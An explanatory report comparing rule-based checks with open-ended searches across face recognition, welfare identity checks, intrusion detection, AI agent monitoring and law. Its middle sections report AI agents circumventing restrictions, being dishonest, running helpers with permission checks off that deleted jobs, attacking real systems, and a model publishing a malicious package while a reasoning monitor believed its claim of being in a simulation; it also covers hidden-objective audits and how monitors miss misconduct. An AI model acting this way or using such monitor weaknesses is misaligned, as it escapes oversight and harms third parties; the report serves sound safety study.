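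Abusers sometimes need accuracy. Someone who has to fly across the country to confront his victim can't try 20 addresses. But if an abuser can rule out a false lead by sending a message or glancing at a photo, errors offer the victim almost no protection.

### AI developers' rules on faces

Since a model's mistakes won't deter abusers, AI developers have to decide which questions about faces it should answer at all. OpenAI faced this choice in 2023, while preparing to let GPT-4 analyse images. An OpenAI policy researcher said the model could recognise public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. OpenAI held the feature back, partly because some places require consent to use biometric data.

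In July 2025 the blogger minimaxir (2025) gave six models a photo of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, and asked for the names from left to right. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL answered correctly, Meta's Llama 4 Scout reversed the names, and Mistral Small 3.2 misidentified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. Some of these models were available for anyone to download, so one developer's refusal does not stop people from identifying faces with another model.

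Anthropic and OpenAI now draw the line in different places:

| Question | Anthropic's guide to Claude's image features | OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a person in a photo | Claude refuses | No specific rule |
| Building a face database | Not mentioned | Banned without the consent of the people in it |
| Identifying people remotely in public, in real time | Not mentioned | Banned |
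| Checking whether two photos show the same person | Not mentioned | No specific rule |

Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide in the table, describes for developers what the model will do and refers them to a separate usage policy for the rules on customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) govern what customers may do, regardless of what the model can do. Their two bans concerning faces cover the gallery and the live search, and resemble European legal prohibitions that OpenAI lists on a help page. Their general ban on compromising other people's privacy may cover a stalker who asks about one photo, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly allow or forbid one-to-one checks.

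It is harder to decide whether a model should be allowed to confirm a name that the user supplies for someone in a photo. This looks like verification, because the user has stated one claim in advance, but Anthropic forbade it in 2024. It instructed Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind" (quoted in Willison, 2024). If a user said who was in a photo, Claude could discuss that person but never confirm that the photo showed them.

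One reason for such a strict rule is that a user with a staff directory could paste in a stranger's photo and try each name until the model confirmed one. The model would also have to avoid denials, because if it rejected wrong names and declined to comment on the right one, the user could identify the stranger from the refusal.

The second reason is that the model has no enrolled photo to compare the face with. When it confirms a name from a face alone, it relies on its memory of pictures in its training data. If the user got the name from a face search engine, the model's agreement also wouldn't independently confirm it.

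These reasons are weaker when the user supplies both photos, since the model then needs no memory of anyone. A rule against all face comparisons would also stop a newspaper from checking that the man in a leaked picture is the minister in an official portrait, or a blind woman from finding out which of her friends is in a photo. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft once banned both identification and verification from faces for every user of its Azure OpenAI service. By 2024 Microsoft had narrowed the ban but kept it in full for US police.

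Anthropic's current position on confirming names is less clear than it was in 2024. The face-blindness paragraph no longer appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September. Claude may still refuse to recognise faces, because training can produce a refusal without a written instruction, and the developer guide still describes this refusal. But the guide covers only naming people, not confirming a name. The September instructions tell Claude not to address users by names guessed from an email address or username, because such a name "is a claim about who someone is" that Claude can't verify.

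### Refusals at the ration shop

The harms described so far come from checks that turn into searches. A check can also do serious harm without becoming a search, if people need to pass it to get food.

India's Aadhaar system gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face. The state of Jharkhand required households to prove their identity through Aadhaar before a shop would give them their subsidised food ration. The aim was to stop people from collecting food in other people's names.

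Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the reforms with a large randomised experiment and other comparisons. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. Between 2016 and 2018 the state also cancelled the ration cards of supposed "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire reported that a survey by the same researchers found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

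The rarity of fakes probably helps explain the 88%, as it did with the passport gate that mostly turned away honest travellers. Neither figure is an error rate for fingerprint scanners, because a household can also lose its food through a clerical mistake or a missing link between two records.

The benefits are in dispute. Muralidharan and colleagues found that considerably less food went missing before it reached households. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors called the reform "pain without gain" and considered the summary of the study misleading. Much of the saving came during a short period when the government cut deliveries to shops according to their electronic records, and Drèze and his co-authors argue that this period doesn't change the overall verdict. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the savings justify the exclusion, and much less about whether the exclusion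 happened.

An average failure rate can hide how often a check fails for some people. Suppose 1% of genuine attempts to collect a ration fail each month. If the failures are random, a typical household misses about one ration in eight years. But if they always affect people whose fingertips are too worn to scan, the same 1% of households never receive a ration.

The government also has little financial reason to look for these errors, because it keeps the food it wrongly withholds. In a policy paper, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend a fallback that works offline, and advise governments to use Aadhaar to improve service for beneficiaries rather than to save money. A fallback makes some fraud possible again, since a dishonest shopkeeper can claim that the scanner failed. But the government bears that loss, and losing a ration harms it less than it would harm a hungry household.

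### When a gallery outlives its purpose

An organisation that checks faces against centrally stored photos or templates already has a gallery it could search. US immigration agents, for example, now use a system built for checking travellers to identify people in the street. The people in such a gallery supplied their photos to get a passport or open an account, and most have no connection with the subject of the new search. A match threshold chosen for one-to-one checks would also be too loose for searching the whole gallery.

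ThePrint reported in June 2026 that Anthropic, whose model refuses to name people from their faces, may ask some users for an identity document, a photo or video, and a template computed from it. This is consistent with the model's refusal, because the user takes part in the check and supplies the document it relies on. But people must trust whoever holds the files. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a separate incident in which data from Persona, an identity-checking company, turned up on a server authorised for US government use, where about 2,500 files were accessible. It is unclear how sensitive the files were, and the incident doesn't show that anyone searched users' faces.

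Leaked identity data stays useful for a long time. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that about half of the nearly 500 million phone numbers in a Facebook leak were still active on WhatsApp some six years after collection. People can change their phone number but not their face. An organisation that deletes the photo and template after a check, and keeps only the result, leaves nothing for a later owner, a thief or a government to search.

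## Monitoring AI agents

The owner of an AI agent can check its log against a stated rule, such as a ban on using passwords that nobody gave it, or search the log for misconduct of any kind. Computer security specialists have compared these two approaches since the 1980s, and the problems they encountered now affect the monitoring of agents.

### Signatures and anomalies

Intrusion detection software searches a network's records for signs of a break-in. In **signature detection**, engineers describe hostile behaviour in advance, and the software reports anything that fits a description. In **anomaly detection**, the software learns what is normal for each user or computer and reports whatever is unusual.

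A signature describes a known attack, so it can't catch one that nobody has described. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, or an employee who abuses his legitimate access, but a lot of unusual behaviour is innocent. An attacker may also be able to change his behaviour gradually until the software treats it as normal.

The base rate makes both methods harder, as Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 1999 paper that he expanded in 2000. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. He therefore treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. His assumptions lead to these results:

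| False alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision if it finds every intrusion | Precision if it finds 70% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

The false alarm rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson concluded that a useful system needed a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. The office's only security officer could probably read 100 alarms a day, but if 98 of them were false, he would soon learn to ignore them. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before its precision falls that low.

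Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors he plotted had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature system in a US military evaluation came close to the required performance, but the systems in that evaluation detected a much smaller share of attacks their designers hadn't seen. He had few studies to work with and considered the question open.

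Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was rarely used in working networks despite its popularity with researchers. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), they argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples, such as spam, than at finding something new. Normal network traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and researchers had little realistic data for testing their systems. When an alarm showed only that something was unusual, the operator had to work out whether it was an attack.

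A language model can help with the last of these problems, because it can explain in a sentence why it flagged something. Its training data also covers many kinds of misconduct, so it doesn't have to treat everything unusual as suspicious. But misconduct is still rare, so the model's false alarm rate has to be very low.

### A million runs a day

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day and ten of those runs do real harm. A monitor finds all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless runs.

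| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 998,990 | 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1% of the flagged runs are harmful. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged run, the day's flags take 168 hours to check, or a full working day for 21 people. A large company could afford that, but a run that lasted all night would probably take longer than ten minutes to check.

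The 0.1% has to be the false alarm rate per run. If an agent takes 500 actions per run and the monitor judges each one separately with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. The same formula links the false match rate of a face comparison to the false positive rate of a search. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about two actions in a million.

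A second automated check can remove many of the false alarms but, as with the repeated tests for terrorists, only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Suppose the second check passes every harmful run and, when it judges independently, only 5% of the false alarms:

| Share of first monitor's false alarms that the second check simply repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
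| None | 50 | 17% |
| Half | 525 | 1.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 1.0% |

Companies often use one model for both stages, with different instructions, because that is the easiest system to build. But *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for testing computer defences, states, "Two prompts to the same underlying model are not a cascade".

### Filters for dangerous requests

AI companies already run monitors on large volumes of real traffic to stop people from misusing their chatbots. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen requests and answers for content that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This task falls between applying a fixed rule and carrying out an open-ended search, because the company defines in advance what counts as harmful but users can phrase a request in any number of ways.

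*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the chatbot's model produces internally as it writes, which takes almost no extra computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. A second check needs to make different errors from the first, and the researchers found that the probe's errors overlapped less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other.

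In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million, for refusal. That 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly flagged, since some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts to get help with a weapon.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first published version. However, a system of the older design that they built themselves refused only 0.073% of real queries, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the new design. The new design has clearer advantages in computation and resistance to attack. It uses 3.5% as much computation as the older system, and hired testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

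An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad exam-style test and 26% of those in a much harder one. Most users never ask such questions, but a professional chemist might ask many every day. As with face galleries, the risk of a false alarm depends on how closely an innocent person resembles what the system is meant to detect. The paper also reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to fool.

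### Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic's staff use agents to write software and run experiments. In an April 2026 report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two monitors that checked these agents' work afterwards. Both used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. One read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and covered all output from the most common coding tools. The other also read the agent's instructions and the material it was working from. This second monitor covered a quarter of the consequential actions in those tools, but only 0.2% of other agent-like traffic.

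The first monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it checked, and the second flagged 1%. A further automated stage discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags, leaving about 50 for every 100,000 items that monitor checked. Researchers then read about 50 runs a week.

The worked example shows why a company with so few reviewers needs the extra stage. A million runs a day would produce about 7,070 flags a week. If researchers read 50 of these at random each week, they would find one harmful run every two weeks. If another stage first removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the harmful runs, reading 50 of the remaining flags would find about seven harmful runs a week.

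Anthropic hid five transcripts of staged misconduct in a day's traffic, and the extra stage passed on four of them. Four-fifths is therefore the best available estimate of the share of misconduct the extra stage keeps, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 28% to over 99% at 95% confidence.

The kinds of misconduct Anthropic found were much rarer than the flags. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the technical document that accompanied the model, reports that monitoring found agents getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of their outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. If these rates count the same units as the flags do, fewer than one flag in 100 involved a circumvented restriction, about the same precision as in the worked example. The true rates may be higher, because the reported rates leave out whatever the monitors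 missed.

The monitors also caught less misconduct when they had more to read. The second monitor caught 87% of a small set of difficult test cases. It caught 63% when Anthropic put a very long stretch of harmless work before the misconduct, and 32% when Anthropic added another long stretch after it. The last test is less realistic, because the real monitor runs many times during a long task. Still, the drop resembles the one caused by adding strangers to a face gallery.

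In two incidents, an agent accidentally deleted large numbers of other people's computing jobs. The monitor's broad first stage flagged both, although this kind of problem was unexpected. Neither reached a researcher, probably because the next stage was designed around expected problems and gave priority to the dangers Anthropic considered most serious.

Monitoring can't catch problems in AI use that it doesn't cover. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started several helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

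Sampling creates smaller gaps of the same kind. If 100 exchanges in a run would each reveal the misconduct, a monitor that sees a random 0.2% of exchanges has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. With only ten such exchanges, the chance is 2%, though it would be 94% at a sampling rate of 25%. According to the same commentary, the security incidents that most worried Anthropic that summer all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

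People can also dismiss correct alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors checked whether the tasks used to train new models rewarded cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Axelsson's security officer would probably make the same mistake after enough false alarms.

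### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which came from other exercises with internet access.

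The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. Only one in 1.3 million of the first scan's flags was correct, more than 400 times worse than in the example of the search for terrorists. Such low precision was tolerable because software did the second check and a false flag harmed nobody.

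The first scan also shows that a question can be precise without being useful. It is easy to check whether a transcript contains a web address, but the result is a poor guide to whether the agent did anything wrong. Anthropic was also looking for a known kind of incident, so the search doesn't rule out misconduct that needed no internet connection.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a live classifier for its test environments. It looks for an agent that aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. If it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

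Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. Another new set of monitors, which read an agent's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, missed the most serious case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

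This is some of the best evidence that the dividing line matters for agents. An agent's opinion doesn't affect whether it has an internet connection, but whether it is being reckless depends partly on what it knows, and the monitor was relying on the agent's own account of that.

The comparison gives the narrower classifier an advantage, however, because Anthropic designed it after learning what had happened. Before the incidents, the company had relied mainly on the setup of the test environment to keep its models off the internet. The broader monitors did catch the other incidents, and they might also catch misconduct that nobody has yet written a rule against.

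### Looking for a hidden objective

An audit is more open-ended than monitoring, because the auditor looks for a fault in the model itself, and that fault may not have shown up in any run so far. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find such a fault without knowing what it was. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the software that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model by questioning it, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

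Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found the objective, but that their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data. The one team without the data failed. The other teams could search a fixed collection of documents for clues, which is much easier than guessing what to ask a model that can discuss anything.

Researchers at Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to stick to an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

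Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would together succeed 43% of the time if someone could recognise the right answer. If a larger pool of agents reaches only 42%, the agents probably make the same mistakes or have trouble telling their good ideas from their bad ones.

Anthropic lists several other exercises in which it planted a fault and then audited the model:

| Planted fault | Auditor | Models identified |
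|---|---|---:|
| Odd behaviour produced by written instructions | AI alone | 7 of 10 |
| Subtle misconduct learned in realistic training | AI, with a brief human review | 4 of 4 |
| Undermining Anthropic, with no training to hide it | AI and a person | 3 of 3 |
| Inserting bugs only after repeated use of the same memory file | Standard alignment audit | 0 of 1 |

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four ordinary models used for comparison. That behaviour was real, and Anthropic attributes it to how it trained those models. But an auditor who looks for anything wrong may well find something other than the planted fault. In the third exercise, the auditors also examined two normal models and correctly cleared both.

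The audit in the last row failed because the model behaved badly only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, and the auditors never created those conditions. Anthropic's monitors did detect the bugs when the model produced them. Monitoring real use can catch a fault without anyone having to guess which situation will bring it out, as auditors must, although the agent may have done some damage by then.

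### Patterns across conversations

Some misuse doesn't show up in any single conversation. A spammer can spread the work over hundreds of accounts, each asking for an ordinary paragraph about a product.

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that looks for patterns across conversations. A language model summarises each conversation without its private details, and software groups similar summaries. The model then titles the groups and arranges them under broader headings, so an analyst can browse what people are doing without first specifying a kind of misuse to look for. Anthropic said it had used Clio to find a network of accounts producing text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

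To protect users' privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations. It can therefore find a hundred accounts making similar requests, but not one person with an unusual and dangerous project. Lowering the minimum group size would make that person easier to find, as well as people with unusual illnesses or legal problems.

Anthropic monitors its own agents with a related method. Software summarises flagged runs and then summarises the summaries, until about 30 reach a researcher each week. The summaries cover much more of the traffic than she could read herself, but she has to rely on each layer to keep the important details.

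### How much a clean result proves

A suspicion about an agent is often easy to test. Suppose an auditor thinks that a coding agent writes less secure code for one particular company. She can give it the same task 400 times, with that company's name in half of the prompts and another name in the rest. If 60 of the 200 programs written for that company contain a serious flaw and only four of the others do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The test might take an afternoon, even if it took months for anyone to think of the question.

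If she finds no difference, she has ruled out one suspicion and learned little about the rest. An open-ended audit that finds nothing covers more possibilities, but its value depends on how often such audits find faults that are there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that the audit never reports a fault that doesn't exist:

| Share of such faults the audit finds | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
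|---:|---:|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

In 2025, automated auditors missed faults so often that a clean result barely changed the odds that a system had one. Current models are probably better auditors, but their success rates are measured on faults that researchers planted. Auditors may not look for faults that nobody would think to plant.

Rare faults are hard to find even for an auditor who recognises them on sight. The agents in the worked example do harm once in 100,000 runs. An auditor who checked 10,000 runs would find no harm about 90% of the time, and the company would then release agents that cause ten harmful runs a day.

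A search for a known danger can give a more reassuring result. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons filters did not run on its models' conversations with about 50,000 outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

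Anthropic later used a model to review the saved transcripts. Excluding authorised testing, the model flagged 62, none of which showed worrying misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company also argued that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. If the model missed half of all incriminating transcripts at random, someone with 20 of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. But if that person disguised the subject in the same way every time, a model that missed one transcript might miss all 20.

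Counts of known incidents have a similar weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence. That is encouraging, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

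### Replays and users' privacy

Investigators can often see what an AI agent would have done if one thing had been different, which they can't do with a person. They restart the agent from a chosen point in the log and change what it sees.

Anthropic used this method on the security incidents. In one of them, an internal research model had realised that its target was real and stopped the attack. From the log alone, its caution appeared to have worked. But when researchers restarted the model from earlier points, it usually carried on attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

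Each of these replays tests one stated explanation, so an open question about why an agent misbehaved can become a series of checks. The results may not hold in real use, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

A false alarm also does less harm to an agent than to a person under surveillance, because nobody goes to jail and the company can restart the task. The user may still lose a night's work or access to an account, and some of what monitors read is users' own conversations and documents.

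According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who had chosen to have nothing stored. Its reason is that a hacking campaign may consist of many requests that each look harmless. The company has caught several attacks only by comparing requests over time. In some of these, an intruder used a customer's stolen account against that customer, so the customers who give up some privacy also gain some protection.

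Searching for misuse that nobody has described yet requires keeping conversations until someone thinks of what to look for, whereas conversations checked live against a stated rule can be discarded once checked. Anthropic could examine the contractors' exchanges only because it had kept the transcripts.

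## Where laws draw the line

Few laws deal specifically with searching an AI agent's logs, but several deal with searching faces, fingerprints and phone records. The EU's AI Act comes closest to making the difference between verification and search a legal rule, while Illinois applies the same rule to both. Courts in the United States and Britain have asked other questions, such as whether police carried out a search at all and who chose the names on a watchlist.

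### Verification in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright and imposes duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight on a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Article 3 distinguishes biometric verification from biometric identification in the same way engineers do. Verification is an automated one-to-one comparison with data the person provided earlier, while identification is a comparison with a database to establish who someone is.

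The EU AI Act's high-risk list doesn't follow the line between verification and open-ended search exactly, because it includes only *remote* identification. *Recital 17* of the Act, on the European Commission's site, describes a remote system as one that uses a reference database to identify people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". This description excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so that they can use a service, unlock a device or enter a building.

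The preamble justifies this exclusion on the grounds that verification probably has only a minor impact on people's rights, whereas a remote system can process the data of many people who take no active part. The better reason is that someone who unlocks a phone knows about the check and chose to start it. The number of people alone can't support the preamble's argument, since India's Aadhaar system covers far more people than any street camera.

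That reason is weak when people have to pass a check to get something they need, as households do at Jharkhand's ration shops. Another entry on the high-risk list covers AI that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. But a scanner that only confirms a person's identity might not count as making that decision, even if a household gets no food when the scan fails.

### A blacklist at the stadium gate

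The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples on both sides of the line. In one, cameras at a stadium entrance compare each visitor's face with a list of banned people. This is a 1:N search for people who do not want to be found, but the Commission does not classify it as remote because visitors have to step in front of the system to get in. If cameras in the stands film an incident and staff later search a database for the offenders, the Commission classifies that search as remote and therefore high-risk.

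The Commission classes a system at the entrance to a block of flats as verification when it checks a face against a database of people who agreed to register. But unless each resident first gives a name or shows a card, the software has to compare the face with everyone on file, which doesn't fit the one-to-one definition in Article 3. The classification in this example depends on residents having enrolled willingly and knowing they are using the system.

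Checking the stadium's fans against a blacklist can still produce the same kind of errors as a search. Suppose 40,000 fans arrive, the blacklist has 1,000 names, and the false match rate is one in a million. The software makes 40 million comparisons and on average flags 40 innocent fans. If 20 banned people also turn up and the software recognises them all, two-thirds of the people it flags are innocent.

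However, active involvement is a better guide to accuracy than it first appears, because someone who walks up to a gate is close to the camera and usually faces it. In NIST's tests, errors often depended more on the type of photo than on the size of the gallery. A fan at a gate can also show a steward his ticket and identity card. But his involvement isn't the same as consent, because he can refuse the search only by missing the game.

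The remote category also includes some fairly harmless searches, such as a broadcaster looking for politicians in its archive. But the category excludes software that follows a suspect from camera to camera by the colour of his clothes and the outline of his body, because this uses no biometric data. Many people wear similar clothes, so such a search could easily lead police to the wrong person.

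### Live cameras and stored photos

The Act's strictest rule bans police from using real-time remote identification in public places, with three exceptions. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing cameras with face recognition in a shopping mall to find wanted people. The Metropolitan Police do much the same from vans in London, which is outside the EU.

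The exceptions cover searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and searching for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing such use. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each deployment, in advance unless it is urgent.

Even then, police may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". For a single suspect, this resembles verification, because the software compares one enrolled photo with each passer-by. At the same threshold, a list of one would produce about one 16,000th as many false alerts as a list of 16,000, roughly the size of the Met's. But the cameras would still scan everyone who walked past, so the rule reduces errors much more than it reduces surveillance.

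Police can still search stored footage and photos, but the Act treats these searches as high-risk. They need approval to search for a known suspect, but not for the "initial identification" of a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. A search like the one that led to Robert Dillon's arrest would probably be exempt. An open-ended search to identify an unknown person therefore needs less approval than a search for somebody police have already named.

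Under the Act, police can't make a decision that legally harms someone based on such a match alone. Two trained people must also confirm the match separately, unless national or EU law treats this as disproportionate for police or border work. Both would compare the same photos, so this is much weaker protection than an alibi.

These rules for stored photos don't apply yet. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will assess systems. Until then, older data protection law and national rules govern police searches of stored photos.

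Two other bans address searches at an earlier stage. One forbids the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database, as Clearview did. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that people who post a photo of themselves have not agreed to its use in such a database. The other ban forbids predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. It would probably cover a modern version of Hank Asher's list of possible terrorists, but not software that predicts where crimes will happen.

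### Objections from both sides of the exemption

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, accepts the exemption for phones and passport gates but objects to the exceptions for police. In *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), EDRi wrote that no EU country had explicitly allowed live face recognition in public, so a ban with exceptions could end up legalising it. It also objects that the ban doesn't apply at borders or in migration detention centres.

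EDRi's main argument is that scanning everyone in a street treats them all as suspects, which would be just as true if the cameras never made a mistake. EDRi also cites early London trials in which the cameras were right only about 19% of the time, but that argument is much weaker now that the Met's precision is above 99%.

The opposite objection is that the exemption for verification is too broad, because the Act doesn't limit it to checks like face unlock, where a failed scan delays the owner by only a few seconds.

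### A warrant that starts with a place

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security footage seemed to show him talking on a phone, but police couldn't identify him. They obtained a **geofence warrant**, which orders a company to hand over records of the devices that were in a certain area at a certain time. Police normally start with a suspect and ask where he was, but this warrant let them start with a place and look for suspects.

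The warrant had three steps, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Google first supplied location data, without names, for every phone it had recorded within 150 metres of the credit union in the half hour before and after the robbery. Police shortened the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the area. After police shortened the list again, Google gave them three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

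This search was fairly good compared with a face search, because the second step tested each phone against more evidence and a phone's movements don't depend on its owner's appearance. But leaving out names protected people less than it appeared to, because two hours of movements may include a stop at home, and an address is often enough to identify someone.

On 29 June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had voluntarily shared it with Google. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected both arguments, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). She reasoned that even two hours of data can reveal deeply private activities, and that people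 carry smartphones to use the apps on them.

The Court had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about phone location records that police obtained on a man they already suspected. The Constitution therefore protects location records whether police start with a person or a place.

The starting point matters more for the question the Court left open, which is whether each of the three steps met the requirements for a warrant. A warrant needs probable cause and must specifically describe what police may search and seize. A geofence warrant can describe a place and an hour precisely, but police apply for it without reason to suspect any particular phone's owner. The Court sent the question back to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

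Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found this warrant unconstitutional. She objected that no judge supervised the process as it moved from many phones to a few names, which left too much discretion to Google and the police. Her reasoning seems to leave room for a geofence search in which a judge approves each step.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the ruling wouldn't help Chatrie because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a faulty warrant. He also pointed out that Google now keeps location history on users' devices, so police would get nothing from the same warrant today. That change stops these searches of Google's records whatever the courts decide, though many other apps still collect locations.

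The day after the ruling, the Court also told a Texas court and another federal appeals court to reconsider geofence cases (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings*, 2026). In Chatrie's case, a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). The Fourth Circuit was still scheduling argument in October (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026), and its decision could also affect warrants that ask Google for everyone who typed a particular search term.

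### Who goes on London's watchlist

In February 2024 a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people, to a photo of his brother, who was on the Met's watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. NIST's tests had shown that such mistakes can happen when a close relative's photo is in the gallery being searched.

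Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court and lost in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), they argued that the policy left officers too free to decide where to put the cameras and whom to look for. The Court of Appeal had found that fault in South Wales Police's rules in an earlier case, *Bridges*. Thompson and Carlo didn't argue that live face recognition was unlawful in principle or disproportionate.

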